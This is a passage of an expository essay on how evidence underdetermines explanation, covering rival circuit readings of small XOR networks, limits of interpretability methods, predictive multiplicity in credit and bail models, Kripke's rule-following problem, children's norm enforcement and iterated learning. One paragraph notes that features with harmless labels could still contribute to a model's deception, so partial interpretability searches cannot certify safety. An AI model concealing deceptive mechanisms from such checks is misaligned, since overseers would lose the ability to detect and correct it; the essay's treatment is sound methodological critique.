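| Inputs | $h_1,\;h_2$ | Read as OR and NOT-BOTH | Read as AND and NEITHER | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both 0 | 0, 2 | no, yes | no, yes | No |
| One 1, one 0 | 1, 1 | yes, yes | no, no | Yes |
| Both 1 | 2, 0 | yes, no | yes, no | No |

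Since $h_1$ takes three values and a gate has only two output values, we have to decide whether the value 1 counts as yes or no. If it counts as yes for both units, the network answers yes when at least one input is 1 but not both. If it counts as no, the network checks whether both inputs are 1 and whether both are 0, and answers yes when neither is the case. Both readings match the activations and the answer for every input.

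Méloux and colleagues also worked in the opposite direction, starting with an algorithm and searching the network for it. They tested for a match by swapping activations. If a group of units stands for "$a$ OR $b$", replacing its activations with those from another input should change the output exactly as replacing the value of "$a$ OR $b$" would in the algorithm. They tested only two algorithms for XOR on this network, and both matched perfectly, in a total of 159 places.

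As the hidden layers grew from two units to five, the median number of readings rose from 38 to 910,000. No network had exactly one reading. Training a network to compute several logic gates at once reduced the number, perhaps because it left fewer spare units.

These counts probably overstate how many really different explanations there are. For instance, a working circuit still works if you add a unit that has no effect, and the result counts as another circuit. But the two readings in the table give different accounts of what the first layer computes, and both meet the criterion.

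### Does an explanation have to be unique?

One reply is that an explanation only has to be useful. Méloux and colleagues mention the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian versions of classical mechanics, which posit different underlying quantities but make the same predictions. Physicists use whichever is more convenient. Similarly, the Clock and Pizza descriptions of modular addition helped predict errors.

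Whether this reply is enough depends on the purpose. If changing one feature reliably changes a behaviour, it doesn't matter that another autoencoder lacks that feature. But claiming that a model has no mechanism for deception requires a complete search. Barez and colleagues imagine a safety team that examines the 1,000 features most relevant to harmful behaviour, finds no problem, and declares the model safer. Features with harmless descriptions could still contribute to deception. Barez and colleagues recommend that researchers state how much of the model they examined and limit their claims to that part.

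Stricter criteria can also eliminate rival explanations. In the small network above, the inputs 1 and 0 set both hidden units to 1. Replacing $h_1$ with 2, its value for two 1s, changes the output to −1, or no. The OR reading predicts no change, because $h_1$ still means yes, so it fails. Replacing $h_1$ with 0 instead also changes the output to no. The AND reading predicts no change here, so it fails too. In a third explanation, $h_1$ counts the 1s, $h_2$ counts the 0s, and the network answers yes when the counts are equal. This explanation correctly predicts the result of every swap. The earlier ambiguity came from treating units with three possible values as if they had two.

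Swapping doesn't always narrow the possible explanations to one, as the 159 matches show. Méloux and colleagues found that choosing the simplest circuit didn't either. They suggest requiring an explanation to account for every state of the network and to give a causal reason for each part it leaves out. They note that the problem might be less severe in large language models, which are very different from the networks they studied, but they think anyone who expects this should have to show it.

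### How much researchers can read now

Methods for reading networks have improved quickly. Researchers have extracted millions of features from large language models, and strengthening or removing some of these features changes the model's behaviour. Tracing how features work together is harder. One method replaces a model's hidden layers with a more readable substitute called a cross-layer transcoder. Lindsey and colleagues used this kind of substitute to trace how a model adds 36 and 59. But according to Barez and colleagues, an 18-layer model with all its hidden layers replaced chose the same next token as the original for only about half the prompts. Researchers can make the two match on a particular prompt by adding corrections, but the corrections are themselves unexplained.

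Oskin reads the model's own weights and activations instead of using a substitute. He could name what close to half of each model's components contribute to the output. Naming what drives a component was harder. His method recovered about 59 per cent of a unit's eight strongest inputs, 37 times better than chance, but was unreliable for weaker inputs. Almost three quarters of what drives a unit matched no category of words. Oskin interprets these inputs as concepts the model has formed, and he could sort some of them into grammatical categories by tracing where they came from.

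Oskin also trained his main model eight times, each with different starting weights and data order. Five runs ended with similar accuracy, and three did clearly worse. The legibility score, which measures how well a unit's weights reveal its inputs, was 34 to 38 per cent for the five better models and 41 to 49 per cent for the three worse ones. The worse models represented less variety, which may have made them easier to read. A high legibility score can therefore be a sign of a poor model, and Oskin always reports it alongside a measure of variety.

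Barez and colleagues conclude that current methods leave many behaviours unexplained and often fail on unfamiliar inputs. Computation is another limit, since training cross-layer transcoders for a model with nine billion weights can take thousands of hours of processor time, and frontier models are much larger. They also consider the idea that understanding a model's mechanisms makes it safer largely untested. In one comparison they cite, automated investigators with access to a model's activations predicted its behaviour no better than those given only transcripts of its conversations.

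## What explains a decision that a retrained model would have made differently?

Suppose a lender fully understood its network and could tell a refused loan applicant exactly how her records led to the refusal. Suppose also that the lender trained this model with random seed 17, and that a model trained on the same data with seed 18 is equally accurate but would have accepted her. The lender could explain how the first model reached its answer, but that wouldn't explain why it judged her by that model instead of the other. Black, Raghavan and Barocas (2022), in *Model Multiplicity*, warn that cases like this may lead to a "crisis in justifiability".

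### From the Rashomon effect to predictive multiplicity

In 2001, the statistician Leo Breiman described a related problem that he called the Rashomon effect, after the film in which witnesses give conflicting testimony. Several models can fit the data about equally well but imply different accounts of how the data arose, leaving it unclear which account is correct. Breiman concluded that nobody should draw lessons about the world from a single model before ruling out such alternatives.

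Marx, Calmon and Ustun (2019), in *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification*, shifted attention from explanations to the people whom the predictions affect. A prediction problem has predictive multiplicity if models with almost the same accuracy give conflicting predictions for the same case. To measure it, they take a baseline model $h_0$ with error rate $R$, and the set $S$ of all models of the same kind with an error rate of at most $R+\varepsilon$. They then calculate two quantities over the $n$ people in the data:

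$$\text{ambiguity}=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\max_{h\in S}\mathbb 1[h(x_i)\neq h_0(x_i)],\qquad \text{discrepancy}=\max_{h\in S}\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbb 1[h(x_i)\neq h_0(x_i)].$$

The symbol $\mathbb 1$ equals 1 when the predictions differ and 0 when they agree. Ambiguity is the share of people for whom at least one rival would reverse the prediction. Discrepancy is the largest share of predictions that could change if the lender switched to one rival.

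Their small example again uses XOR, with 25 people at each of the four inputs. This time the models can only separate yes from no with a straight line, so each must get at least one group wrong. Four models that each fail on a different group all score 75 per cent. Any two of them disagree about 50 people, so the discrepancy is 50 per cent. The ambiguity is 100 per cent, because everyone's prediction depends on which model is chosen.

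Two yes-or-no models can conflict only where one of them is wrong, so discrepancy is at most $2R+\varepsilon$. An error rate of 5 per cent therefore allows much less conflict than one of 33 per cent, roughly the rate of the best linear model on COMPAS, a dataset about whether defendants are rearrested. For this dataset, with $\varepsilon$ set to one percentage point, Marx and colleagues found a discrepancy of 17 per cent and an ambiguity of 44 per cent.

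These figures count every model within the limit, including ones no engineer would have produced. For each person, the researchers searched for the most accurate linear model that reversed the prediction. When they instead fitted 1,100 models by ordinary means, varying only the penalties on the weights, the ambiguity was 10 per cent and the discrepancy 7 per cent. If the models are flexible enough, somebody can build one that makes an exception for almost any applicant, so the existence of a favourable model is weak grounds for complaint. The applicant has stronger grounds if the lender's own procedure could just as easily have produced that model.

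### How retraining changes decisions and reasons

Brunet, Anderson and Zemel (2022), in *Implications of Model Indeterminacy for Explanations of Automated Decisions*, studied a case closer to this one. They used three public datasets, on credit card payments, serious loan delinquency and car insurance claims. For each dataset, they tried 408 combinations of model type and settings, each with three seeds. They retrained the best combination 100 times, changing only the seed. For comparison, they kept the best 36 of the original 1,224 models, which could differ in type and settings as well as seed.

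When the lender accepted half of all applicants, two models from the same set gave conflicting decisions for between 4.35 and 12.7 per cent of applicants, across all three datasets and both kinds of set. The rate depends on how many applicants the lender accepts, and this range doesn't carry over to language models. The retrained Pythia models that van der Wal and colleagues compared in 2025 conflicted more often, but they were answering multiple-choice questions rather than making decisions about people.

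The reasons varied much more than the decisions. Brunet and colleagues explained each prediction with Shapley values, a standard way of dividing a model's score among its inputs. An input's Shapley value is the average change in the score, across the possible combinations of the other inputs, when the applicant's value replaces a reference value.

Retrained versions of the two-weight network can divide the credit between the inputs differently even when their predictions agree. With reference values of zero, each input's share is its weight times its value. Three versions all answer 1 on the training input (1, 1). The rule "answer $x_1$" gives all the credit to the first input, and "answer $x_2$" gives it all to the second. A run that starts at (1, −1) ends with weights 1.5 and −0.5, so the second input counts against the result. Brunet and colleagues proved that for linear models such reversals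 become easier as two inputs become more strongly correlated, and in this network's training data the inputs are always equal.

The table shows how often explanations changed between two models that differed only in their seed, averaged over 1,000 held-out applicants. Each range covers the results for two references, the average applicant and a sample of 100 applicants from the training data.

| Records | The three main reasons differ (%) | One of the five main reasons reverses direction (%) |
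|---|---|---|
| Credit card payments | 51.1–72.1 | 9.3–20.1 |
| Loan delinquency | 35.6–54.1 | 10.4–13.5 |
| Car insurance claims | 43.4–48.1 | 0.6–2.5 |

The middle column is a strict test because it counts a change even if the third and fourth reasons were almost equally important and swapped places. A reversal is more serious, since an applicant might be told that her existing credit lines hurt her application when a retrained model would have counted them in her favour. Reversals in the top five reasons occurred in 19.5 to 62.7 per cent of comparisons among models that could also differ in type and settings.

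Agreement among models on a decision was also a poor predictor of agreement on the reasons. The two were practically uncorrelated on two of the datasets and weakly to moderately correlated on the loan data. So even when every model refuses an applicant, the reasons may differ from model to model.

### The argument from arbitrary selection

The applicant's complaint can be set out in steps:

1. To justify a decision, the lender must cite the rule it applied and give a reason for using that rule.
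2. The lender's reason for using this model is its accuracy.
3. A model from the same procedure is equally accurate and would have accepted the applicant.
4. Accuracy therefore supports the accepting model as much as the refusing one.
5. So the lender can explain how the refusal came about, but it has given no reason for using the rule that led to it.

The lender can't answer this argument by citing its model's slightly higher test accuracy. In Jordan's experiments with image networks, such small differences between fully trained runs were mostly due to chance. The lender would do better to dispute the second step by finding a reason other than accuracy to prefer its model.

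The conclusion also doesn't imply that the applicant would have repaid the loan, or that the lender owes her one. The legal scholar Pauline Kim, whose work Black and colleagues discuss, points out that no one is entitled to have one model chosen over another that is equally accurate. Black and colleagues add that accuracy doesn't require anyone to receive a particular prediction either.

Two US federal laws, the Fair Credit Reporting Act and the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, require lenders to state their main reasons for refusing credit. According to Black and colleagues, lenders must justify how they make decisions only if they are accused of using a method that disproportionately harms a protected group. A lender could therefore comply by naming the inputs that counted against the applicant, without mentioning that retraining the model with a different random seed would have reversed the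 decision.

### Is it enough to explain the mechanism?

Explaining how a mechanism works doesn't require explaining why someone chose it. A watchmaker can explain why a clock runs slow without knowing why its owner bought it. So predictive multiplicity doesn't make a network's individual outputs impossible to explain. But the applicant wants to know why this result should count against her, and a description of the mechanism doesn't answer that question.

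Choosing one model fixes each person's score, as *Non-Determinism and the Lawlessness of Machine Learning Code* (2022) points out. An auditor who resubmits the same application will get the same score, and must retrain the model to see how the random seed affected it.

### Don't human officials disagree too?

Two loan officers can read the same file and reach different decisions, and the applicant usually can't choose between them. Brunet and colleagues accept this point and suggest comparing models with human decision-makers, which their experiments didn't do. If loan officers disagree about more than an eighth of applicants, switching to one of these models might make decisions more consistent, but it still wouldn't supply the missing reason for a refusal. The problem is older than machine learning, which is relevant to whether to use the model but not to whether the refusal is justified.

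Scale also matters, because a strict loan officer affects only the applications they handle, whereas a model can decide every application a lender receives. If several lenders buy the same model, an applicant it refuses at one will be refused at the others. Black and colleagues report that the scholars Kathleen Creel and Deborah Hellman consider arbitrariness in algorithmic decisions a problem only in this situation. In their view, differences between lenders' models protect applicants, because someone refused by one lender may be accepted by another.

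Black and colleagues reply that the credit laws seem designed to prevent arbitrary decisions whether or not the applicant has alternatives. They cite a study of 500,000 credit files in which 29 per cent of consumers had scores that differed by at least 50 points across the three main credit bureaus. This could mean that many people get a second chance, or that many scores are arbitrary. Predictive multiplicity explains the differences only if the bureaus hold similar information about each person, which Black and colleagues assume.

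### Averaging, abstaining and their costs

A lender can also reduce the arbitrariness itself, most directly by training many models and following the majority. Borderline cases need far more models than clear ones. Suppose that 70 per cent of the models the procedure can produce would accept an applicant. A majority of 101 randomly drawn models will then almost certainly accept her. If only 52 per cent would, the majority accepts her in about two cases out of three, and it would take around 10,000 models to make the result practically certain. Black and colleagues cite evidence that voting also makes explanations more stable.

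The vote averages over seeds but not over the developers' other choices. *Confronting Label Indeterminacy in Automated Bail Decisions* (2026) examines one such choice, how to fill in missing outcomes, in models that predict whether a defendant will miss a court date. When a court keeps defendants in jail, the records don't reliably show whether they would have missed that date if released. In the study, the method of filling in these outcomes affected the models at least as much as the choice of model type did. A thousand models trained with different seeds on the same filled-in outcomes would all share the assumption used to fill them in.

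Voting can also lead every lender to the same decision, so that an applicant rejected by one has no second chance with another. Black and colleagues therefore recommend it mainly for a central authority such as a government, which has a special duty to be consistent. They suggest that each private lender might instead pick one acceptable model at random and use it for everyone. Picking a new model for each applicant would give everyone a chance of the better outcome, but two identical applicants could get different answers. Black and colleagues consider that tolerable for choosing advertisements.

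A lender that abstains withholds the automated decision whenever the models conflict. *Predictive Multiplicity in Probabilistic Classification* (2022) notes that the abstention rate then equals the ambiguity, which would be 44 per cent for the COMPAS models. Retrained credit models would conflict less often. At most about half of all pairs of models can disagree about any one applicant, so the share of applicants with some conflict must be at least about twice the rate at which pairs disagree. For Brunet and colleagues' sets of models, the estimated minimum is 8 per cent of applicants in the most consistent case and 24 per cent in the least consistent.

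Somebody still has to decide the cases with conflicting predictions, and human officials also disagree with one another. These cases may also be more common in some groups than in others. In data about rearrest for violent crime, Marx and colleagues found conflicting predictions for 72.9 per cent of African-Americans and 37.2 per cent of white people. They suggest that decision-makers could instead give everyone with conflicting predictions the favourable one. For a lender, this would probably mean more unpaid loans.

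Black and colleagues propose that developers write down and defend further requirements, such as similar error rates across demographic groups, then consider only models that meet them. This gives the lender a reason besides accuracy for choosing a model, and sometimes a better model. Kim, Black and colleagues (2024), in *Less Discriminatory Algorithms*, argue that the law should require a reasonable search for models with less discriminatory effects. But more than one model may still meet the further requirements. When Marx and colleagues selected the COMPAS models for equal accuracy across ethnic groups, 102 remained within one percentage point of the best on that measure. *The Cost of Arbitrariness for Individuals* (2024) cites a theoretical result that finite data make some multiplicity inevitable.

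A lender that documents its requirements and then draws a model at random can answer "Why this rule?" by describing and defending a fair procedure. This justifies only the procedure, and a rejected applicant may still reply that another draw would have selected a model that approved her.

### Do values fill the gap?

The philosopher Gabbrielle Johnson has defended a version of the argument that if the data don't determine the model, the developers' social or political values must. On her account, learning from limited data always requires further principles, such as a preference for simplicity, and these can't be cleanly separated from social values. Sterkenburg (2025), in *Values in Machine Learning*, thinks this argument reaches its conclusion too quickly.

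Sterkenburg's main objection is that beliefs about the subject can fill the gap. A chemist who finds that one sample of a salt has a certain crystal form may infer that all samples do, because crystalline substances generally have a single characteristic form. Similarly, the designers of an early network for reading handwritten digits built in the assumption that a feature detector useful in one part of an image will be useful in others, and they had a reason to expect this to improve accuracy. Sterkenburg adds that even if such assumptions lack an ultimate justification, it doesn't follow that social values provide one.

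He nevertheless accepts that considerations besides truth and accuracy inevitably affect the design. Engineers choose some methods because they are convenient to compute, and he calls choices such as the digit network's random starting weights "epistemically unforced", meaning that the evidence doesn't single out one option as best. He leaves open whether such practical considerations belong with social and ethical values. He also sets aside a different argument, that deciding when a model is accurate enough requires judging the harm its errors would do.

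His distinction helps with the loan case. The lender had no reason to prefer seed 17 to seed 18, so using seed 17 doesn't express a prejudice against the applicant or anyone else. The decision to train once and consider only accuracy is different, because the lender could have given reasons for or against it. And if the lender trains 100 models and looks at whom each one refuses, it can choose among equally accurate models according to its values, including discriminatory ones.

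## What fixes the rule when a person learns one?

Pupils learn to add from a limited number of sums, and those sums fit many rules besides addition. Yet when a pupil is given a new sum, we count only one answer as correct. Something must make that answer the right one, but it is surprisingly hard to say what.

In section 185 of *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), Ludwig Wittgenstein imagines a pupil who has learned to write the series 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on, but has been tested only on numbers up to 1,000. When the teacher asks him to go further, he writes 1,000, 1,004, 1,008, 1,012 and insists that he is going on in the same way. His earlier work fits "add 2 up to 1,000 and then add 4" as well as it fits "add 2", so showing it to him again doesn't help. Wittgenstein returns to the problem repeatedly until section 242. Section 201 contains the paradox that "no course of action could be determined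 by a rule", because we can make any course of action fit the rule. Kripke took this paradox to be the book's central problem, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kripke’s Wittgenstein*.

### Plus and quus

The philosopher Saul Kripke gave the problem its best-known form in *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982). Suppose Jones has never added numbers as large as 57. He now works out 68 + 57 and answers 125. A sceptic suggests that by "plus" Jones has always meant another function, quus:

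$$x\ \text{quus}\ y=\begin{cases}x+y & \text{if } x<57 \text{ and } y<57,\\ 5 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

Every sum that Jones has ever done fits both functions. If he meant quus, he should now answer 5.

The sceptic accepts arithmetic. She also allows Jones perfect knowledge of his past behaviour and his own mind, then asks which fact about either shows that he meant plus, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022) explains. If no such fact exists about what he meant in the past, none exists about what he means now, and the same argument works for any other word. The encyclopedia's *Notes to Rule-Following and Intentionality* reports that Kripke called the suggestion about quus crazy and presented the argument as it had struck him, without endorsing it.

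Nobody doubts that Jones will say 125. His behavioural rule is clear enough for this sum, and the problem is to find the norm that makes his answer correct. (The example also bears on networks: Barman, Naim and Asher (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge to Meaning*, use it to argue that success on finitely many tests can't establish which rule a language model has acquired.)

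### Instructions, dispositions and simplicity

Jones could reply that he learned a general instruction, not just a list of sums. To add 68 and 57, he counts out two heaps of marbles, pushes them together and counts the result. But he also learned the word "count" from a limited number of cases. Perhaps by "count" he meant "quount". To quount a heap is to count it in the usual way, unless it was made by joining two others and one of them had 57 or more marbles, in which case the answer is 5. If Jones explained "count" with a further instruction, the sceptic could reinterpret the words in that instruction too.

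*Excursus on Wittgenstein's Rule-Following Considerations* (Lane, 2017) illustrates this regress with the invented word "gimbling". A teacher says that to gimble is to count 3, 5, 7 and so on. The listener assumes this means odd numbers and continues with 9. The teacher says the next numbers are 11, 13 and 17, so the listener switches to prime numbers. The correction eliminates the odd-number rule, but the longer list still fits many rules. If the teacher explains that gimbling means "counting by primes", the listener has to interpret those words too.

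Another answer is that Jones means plus because he is disposed to give sums. Even before he sees 68 + 57, he is disposed to answer 125, which excludes quus as defined above. The sceptic can respond by moving the threshold. Some numbers are so long that Jones would die before he finished reading them, so he has no disposition to add them. A function that matches addition for every number he can handle, and gives 5 for the rest, also fits his dispositions.

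Simon Blackburn replies that dispositions often extend to situations that will never occur. A glass on Earth is disposed to break if someone strikes it near the star Alpha Centauri, although nobody could get it there intact. Paul Boghossian points out that the glass could break there without changing, whereas Jones might need a brain the size of the universe to add the longest numbers. With such a brain he could also beat Magnus Carlsen at chess, but that doesn't mean he has the ability now.

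Dispositions also include bad habits. Suppose Smith always forgets to carry, so she answers 28 to 19 + 19. If her rule is whatever she is disposed to do, then 28 is correct by her rule and she can never make a mistake, just as a network can't break its own behavioural rule. Jared Warren proposes counting only what people would say in normal conditions, when they are clear-headed and almost always give the sum. But someone who meant quus and systematically miscalculated it would also give the sum. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that Warren can exclude this case only by adding that the person means addition, which is what he set out to explain.

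Kripke objects more generally that a disposition concerns what Jones will say, while the meaning of "plus" concerns what he should say. Some philosophers deny that meaning creates such obligations, but most still accept that it makes some answers correct and others incorrect. The very long numbers and Smith's habit are problems for dispositions even on that weaker view.

Jones might instead appeal to simplicity, since quus needs a special clause for large numbers and plus doesn't. The philosopher David Lewis similarly argued that addition is the more natural thing to intend, because adding large numbers is going on as before and "quadding" them isn't. Critics reply that Jones knows what he means without working out which hypothesis best explains his past answers.

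The simplest rule that fits the examples can be wrong. Everyone alive today has seen a leap year every four years, but someone who inferred that rule would be wrong about 2100. Years divisible by 100 are leap years only if they are also divisible by 400, as 2000 was. A shared preference for simplicity may explain why pupils who have seen the same sums usually continue in the same way, but it doesn't explain why that way is correct.

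### Does the community fix the rule?

The rule for leap years is right because people adopted it. In the solution that Kripke attributes to Wittgenstein, the community plays a similar role in all rule-following. On this view, no fact about Jones, considered alone, makes him mean plus, but we are still entitled to say that he does if his answers agree with ours often enough and his errors look like slips in our procedure. The answer 5 would not look like such a slip. Knowing this about people is useful because, for example, anyone who wants to buy five apples needs a grocer who counts the way they do.

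A simpler theory would define the right answer as whatever nearly everyone would say. Kripke warned against confusing the two, because the simpler theory only replaces one person's dispositions with a group's. Under that theory, if everyone in a village forgot to carry, 28 would become the correct answer to 19 + 19. Some numbers are also too long for any community to add, so the sceptic could define quus to differ from plus only for those numbers.

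Kripke's version doesn't define correctness by majority vote, but Boghossian and others have developed an objection to it. The community sometimes uses the sentence "Jones means plus" correctly and sometimes incorrectly, and the sceptic can ask what makes a given use correct. If there are no facts about what any rule requires, there are no facts about what the community's test for Jones requires.

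A person who has always lived alone also seems able to follow a rule. A castaway could count her fish, get a different total the next day, and find that she had counted one twice. Kripke's solution lets us say that she follows a rule, but only because we apply our own community's tests to her. Wittgenstein objects in section 202 that if someone could follow a rule privately, thinking that she was following it would be the same as following it. The castaway's second count suggests that she can think she is following a rule when she isn't, although the sceptic would ask what makes the second count better than the first.

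Scholars disagree about whether Wittgenstein held the community view. Lane lists Kripke, Norman Malcolm and Peter Winch among the many who think he did. Lane, however, finds several voices in the *Investigations* and argues that Wittgenstein rejects the one that appeals to community agreement. On this reading, the sceptic's problem is nonsense because it assumes that every rule must be interpreted before it can be applied. John McDowell also thinks that Kripke missed the point, because Wittgenstein goes on to say in section 201 that we can grasp a rule without interpreting it, much as a trained walker follows a signpost.

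The text gives some support to each side. In section 241, Wittgenstein denies that human agreement decides what is true and says that people agree in the language they use. In the next section, he adds that communication requires agreement in judgements as well as in definitions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that even if we give up the demand for interpretations, we can still ask what makes some uses of a word correct and others incorrect.

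### Other people as a check on mistakes

In *A Pragmatic Genealogy of Rule-following*, the philosopher Philip Pettit gives other people a more modest role. He imagines creatures like us who don't yet follow rules, and asks how their ordinary activities could lead them to start.

The creatures begin with reactions that many animals have. A trainer can teach a pigeon to peck at triangular doors whatever their colour, but the pigeon isn't trying to classify triangles correctly. Acting together requires more. To hunt a kind of animal that Pettit calls a tigroo, the creatures must think about the kind itself and expect their partners to recognise it. They would probably invent a word for it. But if one calls out "tigroo" and another disagrees, they may abandon the hunt. Each uses the word whenever its own reaction prompts it to, so neither has a standard by which its reaction could be wrong.

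When a teacher passes on a word, both teacher and learner assume that there is a single pattern for them to recognise. So when two competent creatures disagree, they conclude that something has interfered with one of them. Perhaps one is standing too far away or is colour-blind. They can find out which one is wrong by asking the others and going with the majority. With experience, they learn to recognise poor light or bad eyesight directly and no longer need to ask. They can now try to use "tigroo" correctly while knowing that they might fail, which Pettit thinks rule-following requires.

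On Pettit's account, the majority's opinion is usually evidence for the right answer, not what makes it right. A whole community can therefore be wrong if the same obstacle affects everyone. But he thinks the majority can't be wrong about pure conventions, such as whether a telephone booth counts as a box. He accepts that a creature might learn on its own to discount its unreliable reactions, but he considers this unlikely.

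Alexander Miller has suggested that an explanation like Pettit's may assume the rule-following it is meant to explain, and Pettit offers his paper partly as a reply. The account also doesn't seem to rule out every version of quus. The creatures can correct one another only about cases that at least some of them can judge, so their corrections wouldn't exclude a function that differs from addition only outside those cases. Pettit has a better explanation of how someone can try to follow a shared rule and get it wrong, which dispositions alone couldn't explain.

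### How teachers narrow down the rule

Teachers can teach addition without answering the sceptic, because they only have to exclude the wrong rules that pupils are likely to pick up. They have several ways to do this.

When a teacher shows a pupil that 2 + 2 makes 4, the example fits multiplication as well as addition. A pupil who has taken "+" to mean multiplication will answer 9 to 3 + 3, and the teacher can then correct this to 6. The correction helps because the two rules give different answers for 3 + 3. A stated rule, such as "start at the first number and count on", can exclude many alternatives at once if the pupil understands the words.

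Asking a pupil for reasons can reveal a wrong rule before it produces a wrong answer. If the pupil says that 2 + 2 makes 4 "because two times two is four", the teacher knows what to correct even though the answer is right.

### Children who correct a puppet

Children start correcting others very young. Rakoczy, Warneken and Tomasello (2008), in *The Sources of Normativity*, tested whether two- and three-year-olds treat the rules of a new game as norms or merely notice what people usually do. An adult showed each child how to get a block into a gutter at the end of a board, either by pushing it with a bat or by tilting the board. A puppet called Max then came in and tilted the board.

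The two conditions differed only in context. In the experimental condition, the adult had called pushing the block "daxing" and treated tilting as an accident, and Max announced that he was going to dax. In the control condition, the adult had presented both actions neutrally, and Max said only that he was going to show the child something. Each age group had 24 children, and each child did two tasks in each condition.

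The researchers distinguished normative protests, such as "It does not go like this!", from simple commands, such as "Take the stick!" The three-year-olds made more normative protests when tilting was a mistake than when it wasn't, a difference that chance would produce less than 1 per cent of the time. The two-year-olds showed no clear difference. When the researchers counted commands as well, children protested more at the mistake, and this effect did not differ reliably between the age groups.

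The children may have been responding to the different lessons. In a second experiment, 24 three-year-olds all learned and played the same game, and only Max's announcement differed. He said either that he would join in or that he would build, and in both cases he then used the blocks for ordinary building. The children again protested more when he had said he would join in. After allowing for differences between children, the announcement accounted for 49 per cent of the variation in normative protests and 70 per cent of the variation in protests of any kind. Another 24 two-year-olds, who played a simpler version, also protested more at the mistake, but only with commands.

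Protest doesn't necessarily show that a child understands a norm. *Rethinking Norm Psychology* suggests instead that children in experiments like these dislike the surprise of an unfamiliar action and have learned that words such as "No!" and "must" get people to change what they are doing. That surprise can't fully explain the second experiment, because building was equally familiar in both conditions. But Max's announcement could have led the children to expect the game, so surprise may have played some part. Brandl, Esken and colleagues (2015), in *Young children’s protest*, also question how much the method can reveal about what young children understand about norms. Rakoczy and colleagues themselves note that games may be easier to grasp than practices such as property, which depend on many other social rules.

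Kanngiesser, Schäfer and colleagues ran a broader test, reported in *Children across societies enforce conventional norms but in culturally variable ways*, with 376 children aged five to eight from eight societies. They replaced the puppet with another child. Half the children learned from a video to sort blocks by shape, and the other half by colour. Each observer watched a child who had learned the same rule and then one who had learned the other.

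Observers intervened about 3.5 times as often when the rules conflicted. The estimated rate rose in all eight societies, though least clearly in Leipzig. The researchers had expected more intervention in cities than in small communities, but the highest rate was among the Haiǁom, recently settled hunter-gatherers in Namibia, and the lowest was in Leipzig. Children in the five rural societies used commands much more often than they mentioned the rule, while children in the three cities did both about equally.

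Both children in a conflicting pair were sorting correctly by the rule they had learned, so the observer's correction couldn't show which rule was right. Yet 20 of the 188 children who were corrected this way switched to the observer's rule, and children were more likely to switch if the observer intervened more. A community's corrections can make its members agree on a rule without giving them any independent reason to prefer it.

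### Rules passed down a chain of learners

A rule can also change as one generation teaches it to the next. Thomas Griffiths and Michael Kalish modelled this process, called iterated learning, in *Language Evolution by Iterated Learning with Bayesian Agents* (2007). Each learner sees some examples from the previous learner, adopts a rule that could have produced them, and supplies examples to the next. All the learners share an inductive bias, which the model represents as a probability $P(h)$ for each rule $h$ before they see any examples. After seeing examples $d$, a learner adopts rule $h$ with probability

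$$P(h\mid d)=\frac{P(d\mid h)\,P(h)}{P(d)}.$$

Suppose that learners choosing between the linear and hierarchical rules for English questions initially give the hierarchical rule a probability of 80 per cent. A pupil adopts the teacher's rule after hearing a question on which the two rules disagree. If all the questions the pupil hears fit both rules, the pupil adopts the hierarchical rule with probability 80 per cent. The table shows what happens when the first teacher follows the linear rule.

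| Pupil in the chain | Chance of following the hierarchical rule if 10% of pupils hear a separating question | The same chance if 90% do |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 72% | 8% |
| 10th | 80% | 52% |
| 30th | 80% | 77% |

Both chains approach 80 per cent, although the first teacher followed the other rule. Better evidence slows the drift but doesn't change where it leads. Griffiths and Kalish proved this for any set of rules, as long as a chain can get from each rule to every other. The central step is short. If the rules in one generation have the probabilities $P(h)$, the probability of a rule $h'$ in the next is

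$$\sum_d P(h'\mid d)\sum_h P(d\mid h)P(h)=\sum_d P(h'\mid d)P(d)=P(h').$$

So once the rules in a chain match the shared bias, they keep matching it. If learners always choose the likeliest rule instead of drawing one at random, even a moderate bias can become decisive. In the example, every pupil without a question that separates the rules would choose the hierarchical one, and the chain would eventually settle on it permanently.

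Kalish, Griffiths and Stephan Lewandowsky found a similar drift in an experiment with people. They arranged volunteers in chains. Each volunteer learned how one quantity varied with another, and their answers became the training examples for the next person in the chain. The chains started from rising lines, falling lines, curves or random pairs, but most ended at a rising straight line within nine learners.

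An inherited rule can therefore reflect the people who learned it as much as the person who first taught it. The model is much simpler than a real community, because each learner has only one teacher, who never corrects mistakes. A correction would work like a separating question in the table. It would slow the drift, and if every learner received one, the original rule would not change.

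## How far does the contrast between people and networks hold?

The strongest form of the contrast is between teaching a child and training a network. Adults teach a child a rule, correct her when she breaks it, and expect her to give reasons and to correct others in turn. Engineers fit a network to examples and keep it if its score is good enough. If two rules earn the same score, nothing in this procedure corrects a network that learns the wrong one.

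Barman and colleagues base a version of this contrast on Kripke's community view, which holds that an answer is correct because it survives a community's practice of correction. That practice continues for as long as a person speaks, whereas a model under test is checked only against a benchmark, which they call "a frozen record of judgments about fixed cases". They add that the practice determines which answers are correct but doesn't show what ability produces them.

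The comparison isn't quite fair, because it compares a speaker's whole life with a single test of a model. A pupil in an exam also faces fixed questions with fixed answers, and a model's developers may keep correcting it after the test. It would be fairer to compare the model's test with a pupil's exam, or a speaker's life with a model's years of use.

### Sums longer than any in training

Barman and colleagues use addition to show how a good test score can mislead. They fine-tuned several language models on 50,000 sums with numbers up to a certain length, then tested them on longer numbers. An answer counted as correct only if every digit was right. The table gives four of their results, averaged over three random initialisations.

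| Model | Longest numbers in training | Correct at trained lengths (%) | 1–2 digits longer (%) | 3–4 digits longer (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 15 digits | 94.4 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 20 digits | 76.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Qwen3-0.6B with column positions | 20 digits | 91.8 | 72.9 | 34.2 |
| Lucie-7B | 30 digits | 98.6 | 13.6 | 2.3 |

Lucie-7B added numbers of up to 30 digits with nearly perfect accuracy, but was usually wrong with 31 or 32. A pupil who has learned column addition may make a mistake in a long sum, but she can normally handle one more column.

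The column positions in the third row show which digits line up but contain nothing about carrying. They still raised accuracy on the longest sums from zero to about a third, and Barman and colleagues attribute most of this gain to the inductive bias that the positions supply.

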